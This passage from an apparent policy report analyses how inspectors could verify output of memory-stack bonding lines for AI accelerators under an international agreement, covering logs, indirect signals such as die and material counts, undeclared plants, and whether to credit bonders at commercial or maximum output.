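But a live copy of the data will still mislead inspectors if the data is false. SEMI has standards for the security of factory equipment and its information systems (E169 and E187) and for reporting the security status of networked computers (E191). These may keep intruders out, but in an inspection, the machines' owner has the most reason to alter the data.

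For that reason, inspectors need some evidence that doesn't pass through the plant's computers. Suppose their own cameras photograph all 100 bonders at random moments. If the logs show a productive share of 81% but the true share is 94%, the photographs would show an average of about 94 bonders working, not 81. If bonders stop independently of one another, chance would typically move the count by about 4, so a gap of 13 would be suspicious. But bonders often stop together when material runs out, so inspectors would need photographs from many days.

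### Indirect signs of running time

When logs are missing or doubtful, other records can help. The table uses the example of a line that raises its productive share from 81% to 94%, which increases its output by 16%. The percentages are illustrative, because nobody seems to have published a test of these signs at a packaging plant.

| Sign | What it measures | Rise in the sign | Innocent causes of a similar change |
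|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming dies and outgoing packages | Material used and product shipped | 16% | Changes in stock or yield |
| Bonding materials | Bonds attempted | About 16% | Trials, scrap, expired material, a new process |
| Bond heads and spare parts | Wear | About 16% over a year, but irregular | A faulty batch, early replacement, buying ahead |
| Electricity for the whole plant | Air conditioning and other constant loads, plus running tools | About 5%, if 30% of the load varies with output | Hot weather, new tools, other products |
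| Staff and shift rosters | Staffed hours | Almost none if the line already runs continuously | Training, absences, hiring for a new line |

Comparing incoming dies with outgoing packages is the closest check on output, but an operator can hide good product by reporting it as scrap. Suppose a plant receives 1.2 million memory dies, enough for 100,000 twelve-layer stacks, and declares 80,000 good stacks and 20,000 failures. If each bond actually succeeds 99% of the time, about 88,600 stacks are good, and the plant has about 8,600 undeclared stacks, enough for more than 1,000 accelerators.

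Inspectors would therefore have to examine the scrap. Another article of Scher and colleagues' draft treats broken AI chips as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Applying the same rule to failed memory stacks would close this loophole. It would also help to trace individual dies. Records kept under SEMI's E142 standard can show which wafer and position a die came from and where a machine placed it, so twelve dies that went into a secret stack would have no recorded destination. Tracing fails if the dies came from an undeclared source, because neither they nor the finished stacks would appear in the accounts.

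Inspectors could detect such extra work from purchases of bonding materials. Where the process uses film between layers, each bond needs roughly the same area of film, so purchases should rise with the number of bonds. Other processes use flux and moulding compound, and it is harder to work out the number of bonds from the amounts used. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials for chips are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. A film cut for one kind of memory stack would be better to track than solder, which almost every packaging plant uses. Materials with a short working life are also hard to stockpile before inspections begin.

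Spare-part use is a better indicator of how hard the tools are being run on a large line than on a small one. Suppose a plant has 100 bonders with two heads each, and a head lasts about a year at the commercial rate. The plant would replace around 200 heads a year at that rate and 232 if it ran the bonders 16% harder. If failures are random, the yearly count would typically vary by about 14, so an increase of 32 would probably stand out. On a line of ten bonders, replacements would rise from 20 to 23, which is within the usual variation.

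Electricity use is a poor guide to small changes in how hard the tools are run, because a clean room needs conditioned air whether or not the bonders are busy. Wasil and colleagues propose energy monitoring mainly for data centers, where power use is more directly related to computing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using such monitoring to verify that a chip factory has shut down. A shutdown is much easier to detect than a 5% rise in power use, which a hot summer could also cause. A separate meter on each bonder might work better, since it could perhaps count the heating cycles, one for each die, but it couldn't distinguish production from trials.

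Rosters are best for checking claims about shifts, such as a claim that a plant closes at weekends. But the same crews can run a line at 81% or 94% utilization, so inspectors can learn little from crew hours about how busy the machines are.

Several signs of hidden output may all have one innocent cause, such as poor yield. A plant with many failed stacks uses more dies, film, bond heads and electricity per good stack, and a plant that hides output uses more of them per declared stack. Inspectors can tell the two apart only by finding the failed stacks or the undeclared good ones.

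### Declared and undeclared plants

At a declared plant, inspectors can use logs and audits to measure utilization instead of assuming it. They can measure the share of time each bonder spends producing, compare the number of bonds with die and scrap counts, and investigate any discrepancy. If they did this at several plants for a few years, they would also learn how close the best lines come to 94%, which is only a judgment today.

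For an undeclared plant, inspectors can know at most how many machines are missing and the most each could do. Suppose suppliers' records list 110 bonders and inspectors can find only 100. If the other ten were productive 94% of the time, they would work about 82,000 productive tool-hours a year. At 500 bonds an hour, that would be enough for the memory in about 380,000 accelerators, if the operator had the dies and could finish the stacks. An error of 5 percentage points in the productive share of the 100 declared bonders would be only 44,000 tool-hours. Finding the missing machines would therefore matter more than measuring the declared ones more precisely.

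Sales of bond heads and other parts could help inspectors find machines they don't know about. If a maker sells many more heads than the known machines should wear out, there may be other machines, or the known ones may be running harder than expected.

Koopmanschap and Barten think no one can make frontier AI chips in secret today because the factories required are too large and complex. This argument is more convincing for wafer plants than for a room with ten bonders. But the bonders would still need memory dies, which come from a large wafer plant that inspectors could watch.

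### Crediting tools with normal or maximum output

An agreement also has to specify how much output to credit to each declared bonder. It could use the normal output of a busy commercial line, with a productive share of 81%, or the physical maximum, taken here as 94%. For 100 bonders, the credit would be about 710,000 productive tool-hours a year under the first rule and 823,000 under the second. The better rule depends on which violation the inspector is looking for.

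An inspector would raise an alarm about hidden machines if purchases of dies and materials implied more output than the credit, and about hidden output if the plant declared less than the credit. The table assumes that honest plants' productive shares are spread evenly between 71% and 91% and that the inspector's other data are accurate.

| Alarm | Credit at 81% | Credit at 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of output exceeds the credit | Flags half of honest plants; a plant running at 81% can't hide any working machines | Flags no honest plants; a plant running at 81% can hide 16 machines |
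| Declared output falls short of the credit | Flags half of honest plants; a plant running at 94% can hide 14% of its output | Flags every honest plant; any violation is lost among the false alarms |

Allowing a margin reduces false alarms but misses more violations. If the first alarm sounded only above 86%, it would still flag a quarter of honest plants, and a plant running at 81% could hide six machines.

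The physical maximum is therefore the better credit for finding hidden machines. Neither credit works well for finding hidden output, for which inspectors need logs and an account of the dies.

An agreement that limits yearly production may also have to limit how many bonders each party can keep. If a party's production limit is equivalent to 710,000 productive tool-hours, it could keep 100 bonders if the calculation assumes normal commercial output, or 86 if it assumes the physical maximum. An operator with 100 bonders could exceed the production limit by 16% without hiding a machine, by running them all at the physical maximum. If an honest operator had 86 and ran them at the commercial rate, it would produce 14% less than the limit allows.

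The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for using the maximum. It defines a facility's production capacity as its potential yearly output "under conditions optimized for maximum quantity", as shown by test runs, or a calculated figure if no such measurement exists. Bonders could have test runs too, but a run of a few days might miss maintenance and repairs, so inspectors shouldn't simply scale its result up to a year.

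A limit on output alone would also let a party build up spare capacity. A plant with 200 bonders could stay within the same limit by running them 40.5% of the time. If the party then left the agreement and had enough material, it could raise output to 2.3 times the limit without buying another bonder. Counting machines at their maximum physical output would prevent this.

An agreement could let a party keep all 100 bonders if it gave inspectors live logs and access to its scrap. This would give an honest party a reason to accept monitoring and make it harder to exceed the limit in secret. But the party could still raise output by 16% after leaving the agreement, so an agreement meant mainly to guard against that increase should allow only 86 bonders.
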